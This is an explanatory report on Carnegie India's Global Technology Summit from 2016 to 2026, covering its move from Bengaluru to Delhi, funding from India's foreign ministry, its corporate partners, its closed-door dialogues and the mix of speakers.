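# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit and its partnership with India's Ministry of External Affairs

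## How the summit began and how it changed between 2016 and 2026

The Global Technology Summit (GTS) is a conference on technology policy and international politics that Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, runs with India's Ministry of External Affairs. Ministers, diplomats, company executives and academics meet, usually for three days, to discuss topics such as export controls, the movement of data across borders and the regulation of artificial intelligence. Carnegie India's page for the series, *Global Technology Summit*, gives the subject as "the changing nature of technology and geopolitics". The first summit took place in Bengaluru in December 2016 and the tenth in New Delhi on 2–4 December 2026. In between, the organisers moved the event out of Bengaluru, the city they had designed it for, and largely changed its subject.

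### The think tank, the ministry and technology diplomacy

Carnegie India belongs to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank based in Washington. Its first managing director, Shivnath Thukral, said in a blog interview, *In conversation with Shivnath Thukral, MD, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, India* (2017), that the earliest set-up work dated to 2013 but the launch had to wait for the permissions needed for an office in India. In January 2016, before the centre had an office, Carnegie Endowment's press release *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016) set out three fields of research: the politics and economics of Indian reform, India's foreign and security policy, and technology's role in India's "internal transformation and international relations". The founding director, C. Raja Mohan, was a foreign policy scholar and newspaper columnist.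 Thukral had spent fifteen years in television, covering business, before moving to the Essar conglomerate.

Carnegie India opened on 6 April 2016, and *Launch of Carnegie India* (2016) lists remarks by Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, then foreign secretary, the most senior career diplomat in the ministry. He later became external affairs minister, the politician who heads it. He has addressed at least seven of the ten summits, as foreign secretary in 2016 and 2017 and as minister in 2020, 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026. His speeches are a fair guide to what the ministry has wanted from technology over the decade.

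The ministry's aim was technology diplomacy, the part of foreign policy that deals with access to technology, the rules for it and partnerships over it. Jaishankar, then foreign secretary, explained the idea in full at the 2017 summit, in a speech covered in Business Standard's *India needs to show strong commitment to tech promotion* (2017). Indian diplomats had long worked to gain access to foreign technology. They once focused mostly on nuclear, defence and space technology, but by 2017 they also sought technology for railways, farming, water and health. Jaishankar added a newer task, promoting Indian technology abroad through business, development projects and lines of credit. He also wanted India to shape the negotiations in Geneva, Vienna and Paris where states write the rules for technology.

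India built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for decades supplier countries withheld sensitive technology from it, which explains the stress on access. Jaishankar therefore chose nuclear and export-control examples of engagement at the first summit in 2016. He cited the nuclear understandings with the United States and Japan, and India's hopes of joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, two groups of states that coordinate export controls. CIOReview's *Foreign Secretary Dr. S. Jaishankar stresses the need for better engagement* (2016) gives a longer account of the speech.

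### Two Decembers in Bengaluru

Carnegie India held the first summit, titled "The Future of India's Digital Economy", on 6 and 7 December 2016 in Bengaluru, the centre of India's technology industry, with the ministry's support. According to Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016), new technologies called for a "new framework of engagement" that would meet everyone's concerns without hindering technological progress "or core national interests". The standing page for the series has nearly the same sentence, but with "innovation" in place of the national interests, even though the conference was moving towards geopolitics.

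The summit grew out of the Technology Forum Initiative, a platform that Carnegie India had created with backing from Indian technology leaders. The initiative was meant to research technology policy and narrow the gap between the people who build technology and the people who regulate it. Thukral called the summit the initiative's first major event. The plan for 2017 was to hold a "deep dive" on a chosen issue every quarter from March, along with policy briefs, research papers and smaller meetings, leading up to a second summit in December.

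Carnegie India also prepared for the summit by curating *Digital Dividend*, the November 2016 issue of the Indian monthly *Seminar* (the magazine's online contents page misprints the year as 2015). In the lead essay, Carnegie India researcher Padmanabhan (2016) asked which values regulation should promote if it is to encourage innovation. Thirteen essays followed, on subjects including venture funding, health care, banking, education, copyright, nanotechnology and drones. Only one had a plainly diplomatic subject, a piece on new technologies and arms control by Rakesh Sood, a former ambassador.

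Much of the talk in Bengaluru was domestic too. One of the livelier disputes was over whether India should protect its own e-commerce companies from foreign rivals. Sachin Bansal of the online retailer Flipkart wanted India to tell the world that "we need your capital, but we don't need your companies", while Bhavish Aggarwal of the taxi company Ola thought the real fight was over capital. Business Standard's *Human resources should be brought into fully play* (2016) reports that Jaishankar, the foreign secretary, argued that sharp changes in technology shift the balance of power, and that India could become a leading power only by making full use of its people.

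A month after the summit, an interviewer asked Thukral, an organiser, whether it would get India's "Power hub" and its "Tech hub" talking. Thukral answered that people in both Delhi and Bengaluru recognised the need for more dialogue, and that the summit had taken a first step. He listed modest achievements for his own event, saying that participants had identified certain issues and discussed them. When the interviewer complained that software product companies were missing from the stage, Thukral conceded that the choice of topics had not been exhaustive.

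The second edition, held on 7 and 8 December 2017, added diplomacy to the summit's title, "The Road Ahead: Navigating Technology and Diplomacy" (Carnegie India, *2017 Global Technology Summit*, 2017). Japan was the partner country that year. The agenda opened with "Technology Diplomacy: Prospects for India and Japan", a session between Jaishankar and Japan's ambassador, Kenji Hiramatsu, chaired by Raja Mohan (Carnegie India, 2017). Next came a panel on Indo-Japanese collaboration, which took as its starting point the high-speed railway that India was building with Japanese help. Jaishankar credited Japan with two earlier improvements to Indian life, the Maruti car and the Delhi-style metro.

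After those two opening sessions on diplomacy, the programme was much like that of 2016. The remaining fourteen sessions covered subjects including financial technology, electric vehicles, smart cities, privacy and biotechnology. Several panels included foreign guests, among them Israel's consul general in Bengaluru and an Estonian specialist in digital government, but the discussions were mostly about what India should do at home.

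### The ten editions

The table lists all ten summits. On Carnegie India's event pages, the date field sometimes disagrees with the text below it, and the dates here follow the text. Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018) gives 16–18 December in the date field and 17–19 December in the text, with student workshops on the 17th. Force's *Third edition of Global Technology Summit focused on striking the right balance*, a magazine report, has the main programme opening on the 18th, which fits the text. The date field in Carnegie India's *2019 Global Technology Summit* (2019) also starts a day too early.

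| Edition | Date | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–7 December 2016 | Bengaluru | The Future of India's Digital Economy |
| 2 | 7–8 December 2017 | Bengaluru | The Road Ahead: Navigating Technology and Diplomacy |
| 3 | 17–19 December 2018 | Bengaluru | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right |
| 4 | 4–6 December 2019 | Bengaluru | The Future of Data |
| 5 | Five days from 14 December 2020 | Online | Geopolitics of Technology |
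| 6 | 14–16 December 2021 | New Delhi and online | Global Meets Local |
| 7 | 29 November–1 December 2022 | New Delhi and online | Geopolitics of Technology |
| 8 | 4–6 December 2023 | New Delhi | Geopolitics of Technology |
| 9 | 10–12 April 2025 | New Delhi | Sambhavna ("possibilities") |
| 10 | 2–4 December 2026 | New Delhi | Pravaah ("flow") |

### Online, then to the capital

The December 2019 summit, at the Leela Palace hotel in Bengaluru, covered the role of health technologies in combating pandemics, among other topics. A year later the whole summit was online. Carnegie India's *2020 Global Technology Summit* (2020) describes five days of sessions, the longest edition so far. External Affairs Minister Jaishankar opened the summit. He greeted the audience in the evening, Indian time (Jaishankar, *EAM's remarks at the Global Technology Summit*, 2020), an hour that suits viewers in Europe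 and on the American east coast.

The guest list became more international and more senior in 2020, when speakers no longer had to travel. In 2017 an ambassador and a consul general had represented foreign governments. In 2020 ministers from Togo, Austria, Nigeria and Australia took part, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The organisers continued to include remote speakers once people could meet again. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, addressed the 2021 summit by video.

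The 2021 summit was the first in New Delhi. In-person attendance was by invitation only because of Covid-19, according to Embassy of India, Copenhagen's *Global Technology Summit 2021* (2021). A sponsored article, BloombergQuint's *Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit Lays Roadmaps For Global Meets Local* (2021), adds that only a few sessions took place in person and the others on a purpose-built website. The move was therefore partly nominal at first. It became more established in 2022, when High Commission of India, Canberra's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022) again announced New Delhi as the location, with a mix of live and online sessions. Datasphere Initiative's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022), a notice from an organisation with a speaker there, names the venue as the Oberoi hotel. Every full summit since has been held in New Delhi.

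Carnegie India's *2021 Global Technology Summit* (2021) gives no reason for the summit's move from Bengaluru. It may have moved to be closer to government officials, though this is only a guess from the guest list. The programme lists Jaishankar, three junior ministers from his ministry, the education minister and the defence secretary, all of whom work in Delhi. The foreign secretary had flown to Bengaluru to meet technologists in 2016, but from 2021 they travelled to Delhi to meet officials. The 2021 programme also included Bengaluru as a case study, in a panel on what other parts of India could learn from Karnataka about building a technology hub.

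### From the digital economy to geopolitics

The summit's programmes changed more gradually than its titles, which shifted abruptly in 2020. In 2018 Carnegie India described the central problem as the tension between innovation and regulation, though technology diplomacy was among the topics. The 2019 edition was about reconciling data flows with privacy, but it included sessions on 5G security and on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. When the title "Geopolitics of Technology" first appeared in 2020, it described only one of the five days' sub-themes. The others were data, digital payments, digital inclusion and health care.

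Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022) justifies the theme by citing the "weaponization of technology", disputes over data, shortages of semiconductors and India's upcoming presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Panellists discussed the exclusion of Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international payments, as well as partnerships in chipmaking and the military lessons of the war in Ukraine. Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) repeats the theme and adds export controls and the military uses of AI.

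The digital economy did not leave the programme. It became something India could offer to other countries, and the sessions on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant transfers between bank accounts, show how:

- In 2017 a panel asked how UPI and similar tools would serve Indians whom the banks had not reached.
- In 2020 the question was whether UPI was ready for "global acceptance".
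- In 2021 the head of the payments body's international arm gave a keynote on the system's "strategic value", and the governor of Brazil's central bank joined the panel.
- By 2022 speakers from Singapore, Bhutan and Kenya's M-Pesa service were discussing how to connect national payment systems to one another.

UPI is part of what Indian officials call digital public infrastructure (DPI), shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies build their services. Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025) records that officials from the Dominican Republic, Uganda and Nigeria took part in a panel on DPI at the ninth summit. The subject, which the 2016 summit had treated as domestic policy, had become an instrument of foreign policy, close to the outward turn that Jaishankar asked for in 2017. The programme also had panels on American tariffs,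 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and a new framework for technology cooperation between India and the United States.

Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) announced that the tenth summit would focus on consolidating partnerships at a time of "de-risking and supply-chain realignment", when countries are cutting their dependence on suppliers they do not trust. The theme, Pravaah, refers to flows of technology, data and ideas across borders. IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026) lists four tracks: AI at scale, strategic technology partnerships, security and geopolitics, and digital governance and society.

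Jaishankar's speech on 3 December shows how much the ministry's concerns had changed. In 2017 he had described India as a country playing catch-up, which had worked to gain access to technology and now had to absorb it, generate its own and put it to use. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reports that in 2026 he was concerned that technology spreads too fast and too unevenly for any state to control. Governments had once guarded nuclear and space technology closely, but commercial products and open-source software are not controlled in that way. Jaishankar cited the use of AI by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, as an example of a weaker party benefiting from this, and called the result an "unstable equilibrium". Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) reports that he proposed building stronger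 capabilities at home and working with trusted partners abroad.

### Whether the summit is annual

Carnegie India and the ministry both call the summit annual, and the first eight editions were full summits held once every calendar year from 2016 to 2023, including during the pandemic. A notice for the seventh edition lists the six earlier ones, one for each year from 2016 to 2021 (Embassy of India, Lima, 2022).

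Carnegie India held no full summit in 2024. It held a smaller event, the Innovation Dialogue, in Bengaluru that October, and the ninth summit followed in April 2025, sixteen months after the eighth. Carnegie India does not explain the gap on its page for the ninth summit. The next gap was longer, at nearly twenty months, but it gets less notice because no calendar year passed without a summit. Carnegie India used the summit's usual December slot in 2025 for another Innovation Dialogue, which took place in New Delhi on the 11th and 12th, according to its *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025).

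Carnegie India announced the 2026 edition as the "tenth annual" summit, although a yearly series that began in 2016 would have reached its eleventh edition by then.

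## What co-hosting with the ministry consists of, and who pays

Plenty of evidence shows that, as co-host, India's foreign ministry lends its name to the summit and sends speakers. Published figures show that it also paid some of the costs of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 summits. There is no direct evidence that it shapes the agenda, though the programme often follows the government's plans.

### How the wording changed

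Carnegie India described the first summit, in 2016, as "supported by" the ministry. Its event pages for the next three years did not credit the ministry as a host. In 2017 Carnegie India wrote only that it had "convened" the summit. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit 2017 Agenda* (2017) does not list the ministry as a host either, although the foreign secretary spoke in the opening session. Carnegie India named no co-host in the text of its 2018 and 2019 pages.

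Carnegie India's page for the 2020 online summit uses the word "co-hosted". On the opening evening, Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, named Carnegie India and the ministry as the hosts, according to the transcript of Jaishankar's remarks. The wording on the event pages therefore changed between December 2019 and December 2020, though Carnegie India may have used "co-hosted" earlier in printed material.

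Carnegie India's website for the 2026 summit describes the event as co-hosted with the ministry "since its inception in 2016", but the event pages from 2016 to 2019 do not support that description. A 2022 notice from the Embassy of India, Lima, described the summit as held by Carnegie India "in collaboration with" the ministry since 2016. This is easier to defend, because the ministry did support the first summit, and Jaishankar, by then external affairs minister, said in 2020 that the ministry and Carnegie had been partners in the event "for some years now".

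"Co-hosted" is mostly Carnegie India's term. Indian officials have used several others:

- Embassy of India, Budapest's *Conference* (2020) has Carnegie India organising the summit "in collaboration with" the ministry, yet counts it among the ministry's own annual conferences.
- In Ministry of External Affairs' *Strategies for Strengthening India's Foreign Policy* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, a junior minister said that the ministry "participates in and supports" the summit.
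- An annexure to Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs' *India's Policy Planning and Role of Think Tanks* (2023), a report by a parliamentary committee, puts the summit under the heading of conferences "organised by MEA with various think tanks".

These descriptions make the ministry anything from a supporter to the main organiser, and none of them sets out which partner does what.

### What the ministry paid

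The best evidence on funding is a list of payments by the Ministry of External Affairs to universities and think tanks in the financial years 2016–17 to 2020–21. The document is headed only "Annexure A", but its file name suggests it was part of an answer to question 404 in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament. India's financial year runs from April to March, so the December 2018 summit falls in 2018–19.

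The table lists the payments for the summit and for the two conferences that received the most, the Raisina Dialogue and the Indian Ocean Conference, which other Indian think tanks run. Amounts are in lakh rupees (one lakh is 100,000).

| Financial year | Global Technology Summit | Raisina Dialogue | Indian Ocean Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | None listed | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2017–18 | None listed | 99.6 | 100.8 |
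| 2018–19 | 60.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 |
| 2019–20 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 2020–21 | 35.0 | None listed | None listed |

In total, the ministry paid Carnegie India 1.55 crore rupees (15.5 million) for three summits. The 60 lakh for 2018, then worth roughly 85,000 US dollars, was about three-fifths of what the Raisina Dialogue received and about an eighth of what the ministry spent under the same budget heading that year. The payment fell to 35 lakh for the 2020 summit, which was held online and needed no venue or flights for speakers, though the ministry gives no reason for the cut. It was still the largest single payment under that heading in 2020–21. Carnegie India also received 5.87 lakh in 2018–19 and just under 2 lakh in 2019–20 for another event, the India Strategy Forum.

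The list includes no payment for either of the first two summits. The December 2017 summit is also not among the ten events that the ministry's policy planning division paid for, wholly or in part, during 2017–18, according to the annual report of the Ministry of External Affairs (2018). The ministry's "support" in 2016 may therefore have meant something other than money. Another part of the ministry may also have paid from a different budget, which neither document would show.

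These are small sums by the ministry's standards. In 2018–19 it gave 16.7 crore rupees to the Indian Council of World Affairs and 12 crore to Research and Information System for Developing Countries. According to the 2024 answer to Parliament, the ministry gives these two think tanks "annual budgetary support" and backs others for particular dialogues and conferences. Carnegie India's summit is in the second category, and nothing in the payments list suggests that the ministry covers the think tank's general running costs.

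There are no comparable figures for later summits. The Lok Sabha committee's annexure includes the summit in every financial year from 2018–19 to 2022–23, which shows that the ministry remained involved, but neither the annexure nor the 2024 answer gives amounts. These documents also don't give the total cost of a summit, so it is impossible to tell whether the ministry's 60 lakh covered most of it or a small part.

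### Companies and foundations

In *Report 2025* (2025), its account of the ninth summit, Carnegie India thanks the ministry as co-host and lists the other organisations that supported the event. Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, was the "philanthropy partner". The eleven "summit partners" were all companies: Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Salesforce, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and Tata Trusts is the main shareholder in the parent company of Tata Consultancy Services.

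Carnegie India also names nine "knowledge partners", among them the Gates Foundation, the investment firm Premji Invest, the EkStep Foundation and a research centre at King's College London. It does not define the term, but at least one partner helped run a session. The German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that works on transatlantic relations, held a closed-door forum with Carnegie India for officials from India, Europe and the United States.

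The report lists these supporters without amounts, so readers cannot compare the companies' contribution with the ministry's. Most of the summit partners are American technology companies with large businesses in India. The summit regularly covers subjects that affect these companies' profits, such as rules on personal data, digital payments and AI.

### Speakers, guests and publicity

The ministry's most visible contribution is its officials, who spoke at the summit even in the years when Carnegie India's event pages did not credit the ministry as a host. In 2018 A. Gitesh Sarma, one of the ministry's secretaries (the rank below foreign secretary), gave the opening keynote and joined a session on technology and diplomacy with France's ambassador for digital affairs. In 2019 T.S. Tirumurti, the secretary for economic relations, gave the keynote, and Jaishankar spoke by video link.

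The ministry's presence was larger in 2020. Besides Jaishankar, the programme included the new secretary for economic relations, India's ambassador in Washington, the head of policy planning and a senior official responsible for new technologies. Jaishankar held the opening conversation with William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Burns introduced him as a friend and former colleague.

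It is less clear how far the ministry helps to bring in foreign guests. Vinay Kwatra, then foreign secretary, told the Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs that when a foreign minister comes to the Raisina Dialogue, India's external affairs minister is expected to make time for a meeting, so the ministry has to be "very careful of what we commit". The same must be true to some extent of any conference in Delhi that foreign ministers attend, but Kwatra did not describe the arrangements for Carnegie India's summit.

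Indian embassies advertise the summit abroad. Embassy of India, Abidjan's *Global Technology Summit 2020* (2020) included registration links for the summit and its student workshops. Embassy of India, Sofia's *Global Technology Summit* (2021) carried the news that the external affairs minister had confirmed his participation. Embassy of India, Budapest's *Conference* (2022) and a notice from the embassy in Lima, both published in November 2022, have nearly the same text, which suggests that someone in Delhi had sent out the wording. A think tank could hardly buy such publicity, and it probably costs the ministry almost nothing.

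### The two divisions involved

Two parts of the ministry have an obvious interest in the summit. The first is the Policy Planning and Research Division, which deals with think tanks and universities and pays for conferences. According to the Lok Sabha committee, the ministry widened the division's mandate in 2015 to include creating "Indian global flagship platforms", conferences in India where foreign leaders would discuss policy and India could explain its own. Kwatra told the committee the aim was that "the world outside should know what I think", and ideally accept it. He called such conferences "products" and wanted India to have several.

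The New, Emerging and Strategic Technologies (NEST) Division, which the ministry announced in January 2020, deals with the summit's subject. According to Embassy of India, Algiers' *Link of MEA's NEST Division's webpage*, it conducts technology diplomacy and handles the legal and foreign policy side of new technologies. According to the ministry's *About NEST*, the division also coordinates India's positions in negotiations over technology rules, works with other ministries and state governments, and studies what foreign technologies mean for national security. It also helps Indian embassies, which a ministry brief calls "field synapses" in this work, to secure supply chains.

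None of those duties includes the summit. Renu Pall, the additional secretary responsible for the division, sat on a summit panel in 2020 about digital ties between India and the United States. Jaishankar mentioned the division in his speech that year as proof that technology had become "a core part of diplomacy", but he did not connect it with running the event. The division was new in the year when Carnegie India began to write "co-hosted", but nothing in the documents links the two. The only division they show paying for conferences is policy planning.

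### Who chooses the subjects

Jaishankar's 2020 remarks are the nearest thing to a ministry statement on the summit's content. He said the summit was "quite different" from the ministry's events with other partners, because the subjects were different and the audiences "a little different". He also praised the theme, which was the growing political importance of technology, and said he could not think of a better way to frame the debate. He spoke as a guest who approved of the organisers' choice. This is only weak evidence that Carnegie India chose the theme itself, because a minister might well be polite about a programme his own officials had helped to write.

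The programme tends to follow the government's calendar. At the 2025 summit, Carnegie India held a private session to collect ideas for the AI summit India would host the following February. Its Innovation Dialogue that December, also co-hosted with the ministry, was an official preparatory event for the AI summit. The ministry may have asked for both, but a think tank that works on Indian technology policy would probably have wanted to discuss the country's largest AI conference anyway.

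The ministry's lists show no payment for the 2017 summit, but Carnegie India's session descriptions in that year's agenda were already friendly to the government. One praised India's approach to technology cooperation "under PM Modi's leadership", and another called the government's Smart Cities Mission "a laudable step". The ministry's money therefore cannot have been the original cause of the summit's deference, though it may have increased it later.

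### Whether the funding limits criticism

The organisers of a forum that depends on a ministry and on technology companies have reasons to avoid offending either. Even without instructions, they could leave out a subject that might embarrass the minister, or invite a milder critic of a company that is paying for the event. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because nobody publishes a list of rejected sessions.

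The Lok Sabha committee raised a similar concern about the Raisina Dialogue when it asked Kwatra how that conference, which an independent think tank runs, relates to the government. He replied that the think tank was independent and that the government worked with it because it invited political leaders. He pointed to the conference's many sponsors and said that its speakers did subject India's foreign policy to "a degree" of critical appraisal. But he also said that the ministry managed its involvement to keep the government's view and the national interest at the centre. His answers apply to Carnegie India's summit only to the extent that the ministry treats the two events alike.

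In reply, Carnegie India can point to the statement on its 2018 and 2019 pages that Carnegie "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues". Speakers and researchers therefore give their own opinions, and no sponsor can buy an official Carnegie view. This safeguard is limited, because the organisers still choose the speakers and subjects.

The summit's speakers included people with good reason to disagree with the Indian government and with one another, though the programmes do not record how sharply they disagreed. In both 2017 and 2018 Sunil Abraham, who ran the Center for Internet and Society, a civil society group, shared a panel on data with Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer. In 2019 an official from the European Commission and another from the US embassy discussed data flows alongside Indian researchers. In 2020 Google, Facebook and the European Commission all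 had speakers on a panel about whether countries should keep data within their borders, a policy that India was then considering and that foreign companies generally disliked.

Facebook had much better access to the summit's stage than most of its critics. Shivnath Thukral, Carnegie India's first managing director, had become a public policy director at Facebook by December 2017 and took part in the summit in that role for three years running. In 2019 the company had three speakers, one of them on a two-person panel about data protection. Its parent company, Meta, was a summit partner in 2025. The earlier pages do not name Facebook as a sponsor, however, and a company of its size would be an obvious guest at any Indian technology conference.

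The recommendations in the 2025 report give some idea of how far criticism goes. Participants wanted India to amend its nuclear liability law, spend more on AI and reduce bureaucratic hurdles. These are real criticisms of Indian policy, but they were unlikely to embarrass the government, and Jaishankar himself accepted at the same summit that the liability law needed to change. Participants also asked the United States to loosen its limits on exports of AI chips and to keep export controls off open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Looser rules would have suited several summit partners, including Meta, which released such models. They would also have suited India, so the overlap does not prove that the sponsors influenced the recommendations.

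Much of the bluntest criticism may be made in private. More than 180 people took part in closed-door discussions in 2025, where they could speak to officials and companies off the record.

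## Who takes part, and what happens in public and behind closed doors

The summit is a large public conference with a smaller private one attached to it. About 2,000 people attended the ninth edition in April 2025, and just over 180 took part in its closed-door discussions. American officials joined the private meetings, but none spoke on the public stage. The mix of public speakers has changed since the early years in Bengaluru. In 2017 most of them came from business, but by 2025 people from governments, think tanks and nonprofits outnumbered business speakers two to one.

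### The public sessions

Carnegie India's 2025 agenda lists 26 public sessions over two days, not counting the welcome and closing remarks. Fifteen were panels, six were moderated conversations and five were speeches.

Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys and first head of India's digital identity system, gave a keynote at the 2025 summit on the practical limits of AI. He argued that AI would succeed in India only if it became affordable at "one rupee per inference", or one rupee for each request a model processes.

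In a moderated conversation, one or two guests answer an interviewer's questions. The organisers often schedule one straight after a guest's speech, as they did with Nilekani and Jaishankar. The format can produce some friction, as when Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, told Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations that Europe was loading its trade deals with climate rules and might damage its own competitiveness.

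Panels in 2025 had four to seven speakers and a moderator, and brought officials together with people affected by government decisions. Carnegie India's panel on data governance included an official from the electronics and information technology ministry, which had drafted new rules on personal data. The other four speakers came from Meta, Amazon, the payments company Razorpay and the Aapti Institute, a research group.

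Carnegie India has sometimes given visiting politicians a shorter, single-speaker slot, which its 2021 programme calls a "ministerial intervention". Slovenia's foreign minister and a deputy minister from Vietnam each used one to discuss their country's technology ties with India. These slots let the organisers fit in many governments, but the audience learns little about where those governments disagree.

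### The closed-door sessions

Closed-door sessions are invitation-only and off the record, so that officials and companies can speak more freely. Carnegie India held eight in 2025. Five took place on 10 April, the day before Jaishankar opened the public programme, so only two of the summit's three advertised days were for the general audience.

The private sessions were narrower than the public ones and more like working meetings. One was a workshop on digital public infrastructure (DPI), where participants compared experiences from Morocco, Malawi, Papua New Guinea and Brazil, then split into groups to discuss problems such as financing and gaps in the law. Another brought together companies that sell AI tools to farmers. The rest covered civil nuclear power, the security of critical infrastructure, world politics, India's coming AI summit and two areas of trade with the United States. Although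 the sessions were off the record, Carnegie India later published a paragraph on each, so the rule protects the speakers' identities more than the content.

Two of the eight were Track 1.5 dialogues. Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between private citizens Track 2. A Track 1.5 meeting includes both officials and private citizens, and the officials can try out ideas without negotiating for their governments. One of the 2025 dialogues covered supplies of the active ingredients in medicines, and the other AI infrastructure (data centres, chips and electricity).

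In February 2025 Narendra Modi and Donald Trump launched TRUST, a programme of cooperation on strategic technologies, and promised to work with companies on a "roadmap" for building American AI infrastructure in India. At the second of these dialogues, on 10 April, Carnegie India asked officials from both countries, company representatives, lawyers, members of civil society groups and other experts what the roadmap should contain.

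Twelve days later, Rudra Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, and Amlan Mohanty, then a fellow there, published the main points in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (2025). The paper does not name the participants or say how many there were, but it reports some of the discussion. An executive from an American semiconductor company expected India to soon reach the limit of 50,000 advanced chips that US export rules then allowed it. Some participants proposed small nuclear reactors to power data centres. The paper rejects this idea for the near term because such reactors are expensive and take six or seven years to build.

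The meeting was also one of a series. According to *100 Days of TRUST and Trump*, a later policy paper from Carnegie India, Carnegie India had held a first Track 1.5 meeting on TRUST in New Delhi in March. Four more private meetings followed, some in the city and some at the summit. The summit is mainly a convenient time for such meetings, because the people Carnegie India wants to attend are already in Delhi.

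Carnegie India's three-way forum with the German Marshall Fund took place on 9 April, before the summit began. Think tanks and companies joined the Indian, European and American officials under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, opened the forum with a conversation on foreign policy. Presumably with his agreement, Carnegie India named him in its account and summarised his remarks, including his view that relations with China were not yet back to normal. Later sessions covered DPI, American foreign policy and India's partnerships with the United States and Europe.

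### Students

The student workshops, which began in 2018, were peripheral to the main programme. In 2019 Carnegie India scheduled two hours of "KnowledgeTransfer" workshops on the first day, before registration for the main event opened, though the agenda does not list their intended audience.

The later Young Ambassadors programme brings students into the summit itself. The third group, in 2025, came from institutions that teach law, business, public policy and computing. They could attend public sessions and closed-door discussions, and meet scholars and officials. Carnegie India does not say how many students took part or how it chose them. The organisers also opened the 2026 programme to young professionals.

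### How many people came in 2025

Carnegie India recorded more than 6,400 registrations for the 2025 summit, online and in person. At the Oberoi hotel, 2,002 people attended, the most of any edition so far.

The figures for the online audience are less useful, because they are hard to reconcile and because watching a news clip is very different from spending a day at a conference. Carnegie India reports about 2.7 million video views, more than half of them through the news agency ANI, but also a total "viewership" of over 8 million, and it does not explain the difference. It also credits ANI and two other outlets with a combined 592,043 views, far fewer than the first figure implies for ANI alone.

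Figures announced before a summit should also be treated with some caution. On the opening day of the public programme in 2025, The Free Press Journal's *EAM S Jaishankar, Minister Piyush Goyal To Address Carnegie India's Global Technology* reported that there would be more than 150 speakers from over 40 countries. Carnegie India afterwards counted 98 speakers. The higher number may have included people in the closed-door sessions, but the public agenda lists nobody from an institution in Japan, the United Arab Emirates or the Philippines, three of the countries the newspaper had named.

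### Ministers, officials and foreign guests

Jaishankar is the summit's most regular senior guest, but other parts of the Indian government now send many speakers too. In 2025 these speakers included the commerce minister, the government's principal scientific adviser, the national cybersecurity coordinator and five officials from the electronics and information technology ministry. The external affairs ministry sent four diplomats besides its minister, among them Mahaveer Singhvi, the head of its technology division, who joined a panel on AI's energy use.

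The most senior foreign guests have tended to take part when they could do so remotely. In 2021, when most of the summit was online, Boris Johnson gave a special address and Liz Truss, then Britain's foreign secretary, gave a keynote. France's digital minister also took part. Jonathan Finer, then US deputy national security adviser, was a guest in 2023. No foreign minister or head of government was on the public programme in 2025, and the foreign officials that year were mostly ambassadors and specialists, such as the Dutch and Australian ambassadors for cyber affairs and the EU's special envoy for space.

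African officials who run DPI systems came to discuss them in 2025. One panel included Rosemary Kisembo, who heads Uganda's identity registration authority; Faruk Yusuf Yabo, then the top civil servant in Nigeria's communications ministry; Gertrude Kadumbo, who runs Malawi's national payments switch; and Noureddine Boutayeb, who heads a Moroccan preschool foundation. Boutayeb said Morocco had drawn on India's model for its digital identity system and had enrolled 22 million people. The panel was useful to India, which wants other countries to adopt its approach, but the speakers also described shortages of money and skills and dependence on particular suppliers.

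In 2025, the public programme included two sessions on technology cooperation between India and the United States, but no serving US official spoke in either. The closest to one was Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who had also spoken in 2021, while in office. He said the Biden administration, in which he had served, had written its export rules on AI chips mainly to keep advanced computing from China, not to hold India back. People could hear from Trump administration officials only in the private sessions, which required an invitation.

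### Who speaks: 2017 and 2025 compared

The table counts everyone in the published agendas for 2017 and 2025, including moderators and people who spoke by video. Each person counts once, under the employer Carnegie India lists. Government agencies are classed as government, and law firms and consultancies as companies. This method gives 98 people for 2025, the same as Carnegie India's own total, so that total evidently includes moderators.

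| Group | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian government, national and state | 8 (13%) | 17 (17%) |
| Foreign governments and the EU | 3 (5%) | 14 (14%) |
| International organisations | 0 | 3 (3%) |
| Companies and business associations | 34 (55%) | 30 (31%) |
| Universities, think tanks and nonprofits | 16 (26%) | 32 (33%) |
| Others | 1 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Total | 62 | 98 |

The number of business speakers fell slightly while the programme grew by more than half, so their share dropped from 55 to 31 per cent. Foreign officials had the largest relative increase, from three to fourteen. This fits the summit's shift from the domestic digital economy towards geopolitics, and probably also its move to Delhi, where the embassies are. A few people could be classified in either of two groups, but moving them would not change the main result.

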